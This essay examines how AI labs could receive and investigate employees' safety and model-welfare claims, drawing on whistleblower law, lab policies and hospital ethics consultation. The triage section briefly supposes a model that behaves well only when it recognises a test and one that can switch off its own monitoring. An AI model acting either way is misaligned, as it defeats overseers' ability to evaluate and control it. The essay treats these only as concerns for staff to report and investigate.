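AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside whistleblowing specialists and sent the company 13 recommendations. It judges that the 2026 version wholly or partly meets eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so the count does not show how much AIWI influenced the policy.

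AIWI calls OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive that any frontier lab has published. It particularly welcomes the central role of Compliance, because the old policy relied heavily on the legal department, whose duty is to protect the company. It also welcomes the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines. The deadlines deserve less credit than AIWI gives them, because OpenAI set them only for misconduct reports.

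For contested claims, the most important remaining gap is that an employee who thinks Compliance got it wrong has no stated way to appeal to someone else. AIWI also found no account of how independent Compliance is from the legal department, human resources and the executives. Only the policy's European appendix requires the company to get an employee's consent before revealing her identity.

AIWI's verdict is preliminary and based on the policy's text. The group acknowledges that OpenAI may do more in practice than it has written down. Koch, one of AIWI's leaders, is also an author of two of the commentaries on whistleblowing law cited below, so agreement between those commentaries and AIWI's assessments is not independent confirmation.

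AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before they use any internal channel for a high-stakes concern. In its piece on Anthropic, AIWI gives as one reason that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported inside their company. This is weaker evidence against internal reporting than it seems, because by AIWI's own account 75% of the people behind successful SEC cases had also reported internally first, and a company can hardly retaliate against someone whose complaint it doesn't know about. A cautious employee still has reason to want more than a company's promise.

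### What the law requires

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, now gives labs some legal duties toward staff who report dangers. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, forbids frontier model developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing certain dangers, or using contracts to stop them. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem, according to the text published by Counsel Stack (2025), which does not list the press.

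Protecting staff who report to a manager helps anyone who wants disputes settled internally. The Supreme Court has held that Dodd-Frank, the main US law for whistleblowers in finance, does not protect employees from retaliation if they report only inside their company. AIWI cites that ruling as a risk for AI staff too.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The developer must give anyone who makes a report a monthly update, according to the statute as reproduced by FindLaw, and must send covered employees a written reminder of their rights every year. The update must cover the status of the company's investigation and the actions it has taken, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and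 directors, except any accused in the report.

SB 53 entitles an employee who reports a danger it covers to monthly updates on the investigation, but under OpenAI's policy the review of safety concerns is not a formal investigation. AIWI noticed that the policy contains no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or the yearly notice. OpenAI may do all of these things anyway, but adding them to the policy would be easy and would let staff see them.

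A company that breaks these rules faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Employees can sue over retaliation and recover damages and lawyers' fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). For a company with billions in revenue, lawsuits and publicity are probably a stronger deterrent than the penalties.

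LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee under a California contract can safely report a violation of the act. If no one has violated it, however, the law protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear how far that category extends, and an engineer who prepares training data might be the first to notice a danger and still fall outside it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

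The danger must also be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. All the harm must come from a single incident of a listed type, according to Counsel Stack's *Whistleblower Protections* (2025). If a model's bad medical advice injured hundreds of users one at a time, that harm would not qualify. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, object that this threshold suits AI badly because AI's risks are so uncertain. An employee with early evidence of a problem often can't tell how many people it might hurt.

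OpenAI's policy has an appendix on the EU's whistleblower directive, which protects staff who report possible breaches of EU law, as well as former employees, job applicants, suppliers and others. The directive treats public disclosure differently from SB 53. According to OpenAI's summary, someone who goes to the press may be protected if she reported the matter first and got no appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The same may apply if she has reason to fear that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

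An employee may gain the right to go public if her company takes no appropriate action on her report, which gives the company a practical reason to handle reports well. If it deals with her concern properly and on time, she has less legal protection for going public, and probably less desire to.

U.S. federal law is further behind. Most protections for private-sector workers cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, and a warning about a dangerous model may involve none of them. In May 2025, three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) to change this. It had not passed by August 2026. Sayidali and colleagues reported that month that two of its sponsors had proposed nearly identical text in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In mid-October, the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee still had separate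 versions of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

The whistleblower bill would protect reports of "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed, and could report it to a supervisor, a regulator or a member of Congress. To win a retaliation case, she would have to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. If she won, she could get her job back with double back pay (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

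That analysis, also from AIWI, supports the bill but objects that, as drafted, it makes protection for reports of danger depend on the company's failure to "appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues argue that an employee would then have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial.

They are probably right about how company lawyers would use the phrase. The phrase would also reward a lab for having any internal procedure, even a poor one. A court could judge the quality of the procedure only if the lab had recorded what it examined and why it reached its conclusion. If Congress keeps the phrase, it should define what counts as an appropriate response. A sensible minimum would be a documented inquiry by someone who did not make the original decision.

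The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws that contain whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

### Where a claim about model welfare could go

If the employee who objects to a training method because the model shows apparent distress raised her claim at OpenAI, it would not count as misconduct, because nobody has broken a rule. It would not count as an AI safety concern either, because OpenAI's definition leaves out harm to the model. Compliance might well accept the report, since staff do not have to classify their concerns correctly to submit them. But OpenAI has not stated what question the reviewers should answer about such a claim.

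This affects whether she is protected from retaliation as well as whether her claim is heard. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which it defines as reasonably believing that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. Someone who believes only that the model is suffering meets neither condition. OpenAI also says it protects "good faith internal discussion, disagreement, and debate", and a decent manager would surely apply that to her, though the text does not require it.

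She could get around the problem by describing her claim as one about safety. A model in apparent distress might behave unpredictably or upset its users. Reviewers would then look into the danger to users. They might correctly find none and close the case without considering whether the training harms the model.

At Anthropic she would have more people to talk to, because the company has had a research program on model welfare since 2025. Its researchers could study the model's behavior and might suggest cheap changes to the training. But the published RSP leaves decisions about development and release to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and gives welfare researchers no formal part in them. The RSP and the Risk Reports deal with catastrophic risks, so her claim would not be a report of noncompliance. Her remaining option would be the general forum for suggesting safety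 improvements.

Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from publicly raising "safety concerns" about the company. That phrase may or may not cover concerns about a model's own welfare, and Anthropic would be the first to decide.

The law gives her almost no protection. SB 53 counts deaths and injuries to people, and a model is not a person under California law. It also counts damage to property, including models, but distress would not lower a model's market value by the required $1 billion. The federal bill would protect warnings about danger to the public or to national security. EU law protects people who report breaches of EU law, and no EU law requires a company to consider an AI system's interests for its own sake. If she could also show that the company had lied to investors or consumers about its treatment of models, she might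 get protection for that part of her claim only.

An engineer in Lemoine's position would therefore be little better off today than Lemoine was in 2022. If the engineer took evidence of a chatbot's suffering to a congressional committee, SB 53 would not stop the employer from firing him for it.

Legislators have understandably left model welfare out, because there is no agreement on whether any AI system can suffer, and a broad legal right to disclose company secrets on a model's behalf would be easy to abuse. Those objections are much weaker against protecting an employee who raises the question inside the company, because she reveals nothing to competitors and the company can still reject her claim.

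A lab could protect staff who raise welfare claims without waiting for legislation. OpenAI could expand its definition of a safety concern to include harm to the model itself, if models can be harmed. Anthropic could open its formal reporting channel to welfare claims and choose someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer to receive them. Neither company would have to take a position on whether its models are conscious.

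The promise would also have to bind the company. AIWI warns that an internal policy usually gives employees no enforceable rights unless it does so explicitly, and that standard US employment contracts let a company dismiss people at will. For most hidden risks, employees have some patchy statutory protection in addition to the lab's promise. An employee who makes a claim about model welfare has only the promise, so the lab would need to write it into her contract.

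## Receiving and sorting a claim

A promise not to retaliate helps only employees who come forward, and many hospital staff with an ethical worry never do. Hospitals have tried to make it easy to ask for help, and their intake rules are good enough for a lab to copy with few changes. Intake means receiving a claim, checking that the procedure covers it and sending it to the right people. But a junior employee who knows she is allowed to question a senior colleague's decision may still choose not to.

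### How hospitals handle a request

The closest thing US hospitals have to a common standard for intake is *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*, from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), now in its third edition. Under the draft that ASBH circulated for review, an ethics consultation service should have a policy of accepting requests from patients, relatives, clinicians and other staff involved in a case. It need not accept a request from, for example, a hospital visitor who has overheard something about a stranger's care.

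The attending physician has overall responsibility for the patient, so a request often calls their judgment into question. ASBH wants the service to notify the attending, who can decline to take part but can't stop the consultation. At the University of Rochester Medical Center (*Who We Are*), consultants tell the attending about any request from someone else and ask for a summary of the patient's treatment so far.

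Hospitals have largely adopted open access, at least in policy. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed a random sample of general hospitals. In every hospital with an active service, anyone involved in a case could request a consultation. Only 2.4% required the attending physician's permission, down from 9% in 2000, and 55% required notifying the attending, down from 76%. The respondents were the people most involved in running each service, who would know its policy but not necessarily whether a night-shift nurse had heard of it. The median service had handled three cases in the past year.

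The VA's intake form, the *Ethics Case Consultation Summary Template* (2008), has required fields for the requester's name and role, the date, the concern, and any steps already taken to resolve it. A yes-or-no box records whether the request is urgent. ASBH suggests that consultants respond to routine requests within one business day and to urgent ones on the same day.

The consultant then checks whether the request raises an ethical question. ASBH says the consultant should assume there is an ethical concern if the requester thinks there is. The consultant explains what the service can and can't do and drafts the question it will address. VA consultants phrase the question as a conflict or uncertainty about values. For example, a patient's wife may want his ventilator turned off while his doctors think he could recover. The consultant would ask what the hospital may justifiably do, given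 her right to decide for him and the doctors' duty to act in his interests.

As at the VA, the consultant refers legal questions and allegations of misconduct to other offices, such as human resources, and usually refers medical errors to the patient safety program. ASBH's reasons are that consultants may lack the expertise for this work, that they have limited time, and that staff will trust them less if their role is unclear.

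Annas and Grodin (2016), in *Hospital Ethics Committees, Consultants, and Courts*, also want legal questions left to lawyers. They argue that the vast majority of disputes people call ethical are really communication problems, which a consultant can resolve better by leading a discussion than by taking them to a committee. They base this on their experience, mainly at a large urban hospital, and not on a count of cases. Still, some claims at a lab would probably disappear if the employee could see the test results the launch team had seen. An intake officer could offer to arrange that within a day or two, but should not insist on it, because the employee may be afraid of the launch team.

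ASBH also advises consultants to decline most "curbside" requests, where a colleague wants a quick, informal opinion on a live case. The colleague's account may be incomplete, and other people involved may see the case differently. At a lab, a curbside request might be a chat message asking a panel member to confirm that a test result looks fine. If the member casually agreed, the launch team could later present that reply as the panel's approval.

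### Why staff don't ask

In *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* (2021), Cederquist, LaBuzetta and colleagues investigated why staff at the University of California San Diego's hospitals did not use the ethics service more. Anyone involved in a patient's care could page the service, which had five consultants, took calls around the clock and handled about 115 consultations a year. In 2019 the researchers sent an anonymous online survey to all of the system's roughly 3,800 physicians, nurses and advanced practice providers (such as physician assistants).

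The survey received 295 replies. The response rate was 10% for physicians, about 12% for advanced practice providers and 5.5% for nurses. Most respondents had faced an ethical dilemma in caring for a patient, including 92% of physicians and 85% of nurses. But only 51% of the physicians and 35% of the nurses had ever requested a consultation.

The researchers asked those who had never requested an ethics consultation why they had not. The physicians' most common listed reason was that they had never felt the need (41%), while the nurses' was that they did not know how to contact the service (31%). About a third of the physicians and a quarter of the nurses did not know the service existed, although most respondents had worked there for more than five years.

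Nurses and physicians differed most over deference to the attending physician. About 17% of the nurses who had never requested a consultation said they did not think the attending would agree with one, compared with 3% of the physicians, although the attending could not block a request. One nurse wrote that "Ethics is powerless in the face of powerful surgeons", and another had not known that nurses could call the service.

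These figures are weak evidence about the hospital as a whole. More than nine in ten of the people surveyed did not reply, and those who did may have had unusually strong feelings about ethics or the service. The 17% is 11 nurses, and the 3% is two physicians. Cederquist and colleagues also report some numbers inconsistently. The three groups add up to 294 replies. The share of advanced practice providers who had requested a consultation is 63% in the text and 45.5% in a table. The same table has identical rows for whether the consultation was timely and whether the treating team acted on the advice, so one row is probably a copying error. The text and the table give the same percentages of physicians and nurses who had requested a consultation, but the counts differ between tables. One table has 77 physicians and 37 nurses, while another gives the reasons of 83 physicians and 43 nurses.

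Other research makes it more plausible that rank keeps people quiet. *Specific Trends in Pediatric Ethical Decision-Making*, a review of 18 years of cases at a children's hospital, found that most requests came from physicians. It cites earlier work in which other members of the treatment team had the impression that the team's leader must approve a request. *Perceptions and experiences of female nurses*, an interview study of conscientious objection to end-of-life care in Greece, found that four nurses thought objecting would be pointless. The researchers also concluded that nurses feared isolation, bullying and gossip.

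In some settings, nurses often start ethics consultations. In *Utilization and Evaluation of Ethics Consultation Services in Neonatal Intensive Care*, 103 respondents said who had started their most recent consultations, naming physicians 141 times and nurses 114 times. But many of those nurses were head nurses, and most of the physicians held senior posts.

### A junior researcher who doubts a launch

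Suppose a researcher who joined a lab eight months ago reads the transcripts of a safety test and doubts that the model is ready for launch. The launch lead roughly corresponds to the attending physician, but may also be her manager or have a say in her performance review. Hundreds of colleagues may have worked toward the launch date, and several people senior to her have read the same transcripts without objecting. She may conclude that they know something she doesn't. This kind of deference is hard to overcome because she will sometimes be right.

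The lab should adopt the hospitals' rule that the person in charge can respond to a claim but can't block it. That rule already existed in San Diego, and it wasn't enough. The lab could also ask staff about their doubts instead of waiting for them to come forward, because answering a direct question takes less courage than filing a complaint against your boss's project. Before each launch, an intake officer from outside the launch team could ask everyone who worked on the safety tests, one at a time, whether they have a doubt that the launch review has not dealt with.

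Staff should also know the intake officer before they have a claim to make. After the survey, the San Diego service began weekly ethics rounds in three critical care units and posted information about who could call on the hospital's internal website. It also planned to survey staff after each consultation. Cederquist and colleagues had not yet measured whether any of this increased requests from nurses. At a lab, the intake officer could do the equivalent of rounds by sitting in on the testing teams' regular meetings.

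Staff also need to know the outcomes of earlier claims. Some San Diego nurses thought the service rubber-stamped doctors' decisions, and a researcher who thinks her lab's panel does the same for decisions there has little reason to bring it a claim.

### A triage rule for labs

A lab could send alleged rule breaches to investigators and disputes about facts or values to a panel. It could also put an immediate hold on anything that might do serious harm before either group could report. The intake officer should consider the hold first, since the other decisions can wait a day.

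An engineer who reports that her manager skipped a required safety test should get an investigator, even if the omission seems accidental. A researcher who suspects that a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test should get a panel that can order an experiment. An employee who objects to a training method because the model appears distressed should get the same kind of panel, though its main work may be to weigh a possible harm to the model against the known drawbacks of changing the method.

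If one memo contains all of these claims, the intake officer should split it but stay responsible for the whole memo until every part has an answer.

For the immediate hold, a form that asks by what date a decision would come too late, and why, would work better than a yes-or-no urgency box, which is too crude. If an employee reports on Tuesday that a model can switch off its own monitoring, and the launch is on Thursday, an officer on call should be able to postpone the launch for a few days without first deciding whether she is right. The hold should expire unless someone with more authority renews it, so that a doubtful claim can't stop a project indefinitely.

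When placing a hold, the officer should choose whichever course is easiest to reverse, which need not mean switching something off. If the claim is that a new security patch has a flaw, for example, removing the patch might expose the company to a worse attack. The same rule applies to welfare claims. If a team plans to delete the only copy of a model, and an employee thinks the model may have interests, the lab can keep the file for another week at very little cost. An experiment designed to keep a model in apparent distress all weekend can usually wait until Monday.

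Employees will request holds that turn out to be unnecessary, and the lab has to accept this. Hospitals have the same problem with emergency calls. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, a review of research on how nurses respond when patients suddenly get worse, describes fear of reprimand as a common reason for delay. One nurse wanted somebody senior to back her up when the doctor scolded her for calling the emergency team. If a launch lead complains publicly about a false alarm, the next person with a doubt may wait until she is certain, and the model may already be released by then.

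### Anonymous, repeated and collective claims

Hospitals disagree about anonymous requests. ASBH notes that some accept them because staff fear retaliation. Others object that the consultant has nobody to reply to and may look like a meddler, and that such requests are typically allegations of misconduct. VA services generally refuse them, but Relias Media's *‘Mere Presence’ of Ethicist Can Encourage Nursing Participation* includes advice that ethicists should offer anonymous consultations so that nurses can speak without risking reprisal.

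The case for accepting anonymous claims is stronger at a lab than at a hospital, because an engineer can rerun a test without knowing who doubted the result, while an ethics consultant can hardly advise on a patient's care without talking to the people involved. Reporting services such as OpenAI's also let staff answer follow-up questions anonymously, which removes much of the hospitals' objection. On a team of six, though, the details of a claim may still reveal who made it. ASBH distinguishes anonymous requests from confidential ones, in which the consultant knows the requester's name but keeps it from others. A lab should offer both options and warn employees who use them that colleagues may guess their identity.

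Sometimes an employee will make a claim that the lab has already rejected. The intake officer should reopen it if the employee has new evidence or if the model has changed, because a test of an earlier model may be weak evidence about the current one. Otherwise, the officer can send the employee the earlier findings and close the claim. But if the lab rejected the original claim at intake and no panel considered it, a different person should read it. The officer should not hold a reputation for complaining against the employee, since someone whose earlier claims were wrong may still be right this time.

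When many employees make the same claim, the intake officer needs to find out how many of them saw the problem themselves. If 40 people sign a memo, it may be that only one of them saw the problem and the other 39 signed because they trust her. Reports from three engineers who separately noticed the same odd behavior on different projects are better evidence. The 39 still deserve an answer, and their support is a good reason to move the case up the queue, because it makes the dispute more likely to become public.

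The reverse mistake is to treat a lack of support as evidence against a claim. Google's spokesman countered Blake Lemoine's claims by saying that none of the hundreds of others who had talked with LaMDA was known to have made similar ones. Most of them probably did disagree with him. But if half of a hospital's doctors and most of its nurses never call an ethics service that is open to them, a company can't learn much from its employees' silence.

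### Screening weak claims

A lab can't put every claim before a panel, because the people who could test the claims also have other safety work. Hospital experience suggests that a lab is more likely to receive too few claims than too many, though AI researchers may be less deferential than nurses. Researchers can also have a model write a polished 20-page memo in minutes, so the intake officer should ignore length and polish.

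The employee should have to describe what she saw, attach the transcript or log if she has it, and explain what harm she thinks could follow, but she should not have to prove anything. If she lacks access to the relevant data, the officer should get it for her or find someone who can look at it for her. Lemoine gave Google's executives an edited transcript, and the obvious first step for an intake officer would have been to ask for the full one.

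The officer can then ask whether the claim, if true, would change anything the lab is doing or planning. If it would, and an engineer could check it in an afternoon, she should have it checked, since arguing over whether it deserves attention could easily take longer. Checks that take much more work need a better reason, such as a very large possible harm or evidence from more than one source. The officer should first talk with anyone who reports only a feeling that a model is dangerous, because experienced testers sometimes notice a problem before they can describe it.

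It should be harder to reject a claim than to send it to the panel. Two readers from outside the team whose work is in question could screen each claim. Either could send it to the panel, but both would have to agree to reject it. They would give the employee their reasons in writing and let her revise the claim once, for two different readers. Every few months the panel should read a random sample of the rejected claims, plus all those that alleged a catastrophic danger. If it finds several it would have wanted to hear, the screening is too strict.

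## Investigating and deliberating

Someone has to investigate a claim that passes screening. At a hospital, this may be the whole ethics committee, a small team or one trained consultant. The choice affects how soon the requester gets an answer and how many people could catch a mistake in it.

### Committee, team or single consultant

A full committee brings the widest expertise to a case, but it is slow because all the members have to meet, and it takes a great deal of staff time. A frightened family may say very little to a dozen professionals around a table. The VA warns in its primer that many people sharing responsibility for a decision can become complacent and fall into "groupthink". The VA still thinks the full committee may be especially useful for difficult cases that could set a precedent or end up in the media or the courts.

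A single consultant is usually the fastest option. *A Process and Format for Clinical Ethics Consultation*, by Orr and Shelton, describes how one works. The consultant speaks with the person who made the request, reads the patient's chart, and talks with the bedside nurse, the doctors and the family. If the patient came from a nursing home, the consultant may call the staff there too. The consultant almost always visits the patient, even one who can't hold a conversation. Orr and Shelton aim to put a finished report in the chart on the day of the request. But one person must have all the necessary knowledge, with fewer checks on his or her biases. The VA therefore considers this form suitable only for the most straightforward cases and the most proficient consultants.

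A small team is a compromise. It can send one member to the bedside and have the others question that member's report, and the hospital can choose its members to suit the case.

MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland, moved from full-committee consultations to small teams. Before the change, it handled about seven cases a year, according to *Clinical Ethics Consultation and Ethics Integration in an Urban Public Hospital* (2009). That was close to a rough national average, but probably well below average for such a large hospital. A cumbersome committee may have discouraged requests, although staff also stay away for other reasons, as the San Diego survey found. The MetroHealth article also cites a national survey in which small teams were the most common form, at 68%, followed by full committees at 23% and single consultants at 9%.

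Some hospitals now give most of the work to professional ethicists. Hilary Mabel, an ethicist at Emory University, argues in *Are Ethics Committees Effective?* (2024) that the field has matured enough to try new approaches. According to the Catholic Health Association's *The Future Shape of Ethics*, a trained team now handles live cases in many Catholic health systems, while the committee reviews them afterwards and works on policy and education.

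A lab could give each claim to a team of three. For a doubt about a model's behavior in tests, two members should be able to design the experiment, and the third should come from another field and be willing to ask basic questions. The whole panel should see the team's draft if the claim could stop a launch or set a precedent. In *Ethics Committee Handbook* (Flanigan, 2018), the small group reports to the full committee after giving its advice. This makes sense when a patient can't wait, but a lab that has placed a hold on a launch usually has time for the panel to read the draft first.

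### A consultation step by step

The VA teaches its consultants a five-step method called CASES: clarify the request, assemble the information, synthesize it, explain the result, and support the process afterwards. PALTmed, an association for long-term care medicine, considers the method suitable for other settings. The VA's *Ethics Case Consultation Summary* (2007) illustrates the method with a fictional case.

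Benjamin Ruiz, 72, is in intensive care with tuberculosis. He is on a ventilator and too confused to make decisions. His son Robert wants the hospital to add treatments recommended by Edgar Cayce, a psychic who died in 1945: apple brandy fumes through the breathing tube, a mixture of figs, cornmeal and milk through the feeding tube, and olive oil rubs. The attending physician, Dr. Button, is unwilling and asks for an ethics consultation.

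**Clarify.** The consultants first work out what the dispute is about. Dr. Button wants to respect the family's role in decisions, but thinks the treatments would compromise her professional standards. The consultants ask whether it would be ethically justifiable to refuse to provide the treatments. They leave aside whether Cayce was right, because that is a medical question.

**Assemble.** They read the chart and speak with Dr. Button, a resident, a nurse, the son and, through an interpreter, the patient's wife, who has left the decisions to Robert. They learn that Mr. Ruiz never followed Cayce, and that Robert is asking for what he thinks best, without any earlier wish of his father's to guide him. Dr. Button objects mostly on safety grounds. The fumes could damage the ventilator, and the food could clog the feeding tube and leave the patient undernourished. The team has much weaker objections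 to the olive oil, which departs from the usual nursing routine and might attract insects.

The VA wants consultants to check important information with more than one source and to avoid giving too much weight to whatever they heard first. It also wants them to separate facts from value judgments. A doctor who calls dialysis "futile" may mean that it can't work, or that it would work but isn't worth doing for a patient with severe cognitive impairments. Similarly, "low risk" at a lab could mean that the testers found no dangerous behavior, or that they found some and considered it acceptable, so an investigator should ask which meaning was intended.

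**Synthesize.** The consultants meet with the family and the treatment team. The VA recommends gathering most of the information beforehand, because people may not speak freely in a group and nobody can check their statements on the spot. The consultants then compare three options. They reject giving all the treatments, because some would probably cause harm. Refusing them all is justifiable only if the team first considers whether it could reasonably allow any. They also find it justifiable to negotiate a plan that includes only the safe treatments.

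The consultants conclude that the decision belongs to Dr. Button. Robert can accept or refuse treatment for his father, but he can't make doctors provide treatment that is harmful or outside accepted practice. Robert and Dr. Button don't reach agreement. Robert thinks the team is closed-minded, and Dr. Button promises only to try to keep an open mind. The consultants recommend considering the olive oil further, perhaps on a trial basis.

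**Explain.** The consultants tell the people involved what they concluded and why, and put a note in the patient's record.

**Support.** The consultants plan to check with the family and the team after a week. If nobody has followed a recommendation, the VA wants the consultants to find out why, since the advice may have been impractical. They should also look for wider problems, such as an unclear policy that will cause the same dispute again.

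The VA wrote this case to teach the method, so it is not evidence that the method works, but it is a good example of careful deliberation. The consultants split an all-or-nothing request into parts and found that the objections to one part were weak. A lab panel could do the same when an employee asks it to stop a training run because a model seems distressed. Perhaps one batch of training examples produces most of the apparent distress, and the team could remove that batch with little loss.

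At a lab, the second step would often take the longest, because the panel may have to wait for a new experiment.

### Should the panel give an answer?

Ethics consultants disagree about whether to tell people what to do. Those who favor facilitation want to help the parties reach their own agreement, within accepted ethical limits. Others think the consultant should recommend an answer, as a heart specialist would if another doctor asked for advice.

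ASBH treats facilitation as the standard approach but allows recommendations. Most recommendations concern the next step, such as trying to reach the patient's daughter. Consultants should also advise against an unethical course and say when only one option is justifiable. If several options are acceptable, consultants should be careful about recommending one, because they may impose their own values. Many services combine the approaches. For example, Chillicothe VA Medical Center (2023) tells patients that its consultants will identify options and make recommendations.

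*Is there a need for a clear advice?* (Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, 2021) summarizes the arguments for and against ethics consultants making recommendations. Supporters say recommendations are closest to ordinary medical practice and best promote good outcomes for patients. Critics ask what expertise entitles a consultant to decide an ethical question, and object that a recommendation can mark one side as the loser.

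The researchers then looked at what people who asked for help wanted. They analyzed the records of all 243 consultations at a 1,400-bed university hospital in Aachen, Germany, between September 2008 and December 2019. The service always began with facilitation, usually a meeting led by one or two committee members. If that didn't settle the matter, the parties could ask for a formal consultation with three to five members, who typically gave a recommendation. In urgent cases, the parties could get a recommendation at the end of the first meeting. The service could also give its own advice if the parties agreed on something clearly unethical, but it never had to.

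The records showed whether the service had given a recommendation in 236 of the cases. It had done so in 131 of them, or 55.5%, always because the parties asked. The rate varied a good deal with the circumstances:

| Circumstance | Share of consultations ending in a recommendation |
|---|---|
| A physician asked for the consultation | 61.9% |
| Someone else asked | 26.2% |
| Relatives were absent | 72.1% |
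| Relatives were present | 47.2% |
| The ward had no regular ethics rounds | 63.4% |
| The ward had ethics rounds | 42.9% |

Recommendations were also somewhat less common when there was a personal conflict. Urgency made no significant difference to how often they were given.

Schmitz and colleagues suggest that physicians ask for recommendations because they are used to getting them from other specialists. Ethics rounds, in which an ethicist joins a ward's regular discussion of its patients, may also make staff more confident about deciding for themselves. Both explanations are plausible, but the study can't confirm them. It covers one hospital, and physicians made 81% of the requests. The neurology and pediatric clinics had no ethics rounds and also asked for more recommendations, so the difference may come from the kind of patients they treat. The researchers also didn't measure whether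 cases with a recommendation turned out better.

The study suggests that a service may not have to choose one approach, since the parties in Aachen used both. A lab panel could also start by looking for an agreement. For example, a team that disagrees about a training method might accept a less expensive precaution that nobody had considered.

But a lab panel should give its own answer more often than ASBH advises hospital consultants to. Agreement does not settle a factual dispute, since a researcher and a launch lead can agree that a model is safe and both be wrong. A facilitator may also mistake deference for consent if the researcher drops her objection after an hour with her boss. The VA asks consultants to "level the playing field" in meetings so that less powerful people get a hearing. That helps, but a researcher who has to work for the launch lead next week may still give in. The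 panel should therefore write down its own finding even if the two sides say they have settled the matter.

When a dispute is about values, the panel can say which options it considers justifiable and which it prefers, and leave the choice to whoever has the authority to make it. At the VA, ethics consultants must tell that person's superior if the person insists on an unjustifiable option, for instance if a physician intends to give blood to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused it. A lab panel would need similar access to the board.

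### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Hospitals ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, to decide for a patient who can't. Under VA policy, surrogates must follow the patient's preferences and values if they know them, and otherwise choose what is in his or her best interests. A consultant might ask a wife, "If your husband were able to talk to us, what would he say?" to remind her that she is there to report his wishes, which may differ from hers.

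Flanigan shows how easily a loving relative can lose sight of this. Jennie M., the 79-year-old in her teaching case, lives in a nursing home and can no longer make decisions. Years ago she initialed a form refusing tube feeding and told her daughter Mary she didn't want to be kept alive on a machine. She now eats so slowly that an aide may spend more than two hours feeding her. Mary and the nursing director agree on a feeding tube. Mary doesn't think of it as a machine, and she doubts her mother understood the form.

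A hospital admissions clerk notices that the plan contradicts the form and calls the chair of the ethics committee. The chair gathers a small group and asks the nursing home not to move Jennie yet. Flanigan wants the group to ask Mary what her mother would want and suggest she talk with her mother's friends. One option is to try the tube for two to four weeks and then reconsider. Nobody in this case is acting in bad faith, but without the clerk, the person with authority to speak for Jennie might have overruled her by accident.

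Some patients can't make their own decisions and have no surrogate to decide for them. In *Life Support for Patients without a Surrogate Decision Maker* (2007), White and colleagues found that such patients made up 5.5% of deaths in intensive care at seven US medical centers. Doctors considered limiting life support for 37 such patients, and in 30 of those cases they decided without review by the hospital or a court. Those decisions may have been good, but no one independent of the doctors had to defend the patient's interests. The VA has a set process for these patients, which its ethics consultants help carry out.

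### Animals in research

Laboratory animals have never had wishes that a surrogate could report. US law makes a committee responsible for protecting them. The Animal Welfare Act's regulations require a research facility to have an institutional animal care and use committee, which includes a veterinarian and at least one person with no other connection to the facility. The outside member represents the community's interest in the proper treatment of animals.

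The committee must review complaints from the public and reports of noncompliance from laboratory staff, and investigate them if warranted. It can suspend an experiment by majority vote, and the facility's executives can't approve an experiment it hasn't approved. The regulations forbid retaliation against staff who report violations. AI lab employees who have concerns about a model have no comparable system.

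The wording has a familiar gap, because a technician who thinks an approved procedure is cruel, although it breaks no rule, is not reporting noncompliance. A separate federal policy for institutions with public health funding requires the committee to review any "concerns involving the care and use of animals". A lab writing its own rule should copy that broader wording. The federal policy also covers the mice and rats that make up most laboratory animals, which the Act excludes if they were bred for research.

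Committees that review animal research have considerable power, but their judgments can be inconsistent. For *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research* (2001), Plous and Herzog collected 150 recently reviewed proposals from committees at 50 colleges and universities. A second committee then reviewed each proposal without knowing the first one's verdict. The two committees agreed no more often than they would have by chance. A lab could run the same check by occasionally giving one claim to two separate teams.

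### Who could speak for a model

A surrogate for a model would have trouble applying either of the standards hospitals use. A model can state preferences, but these come from its training, and the company can change them with more training. Acting in the model's best interests would require some idea of what is good for it, if anything is. Unlike Mr. Ruiz, the model can answer questions, but it is hard to judge how much weight its answers deserve as evidence.

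*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests for other reasons, and that companies should start to prepare. As an early step, it proposes that they appoint an AI welfare officer to be responsible for the subject. The officer would advise on decisions that might affect models' welfare but would not make them alone. Kyle Fish, a coauthor of the report, joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on model welfare.

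An officer would cost little and would be responsible for welfare claims that might otherwise be nobody's job. An employee worried about a model's apparent distress in training would know whom to call, and the officer would have time to read the research and learn how the company trains its models.

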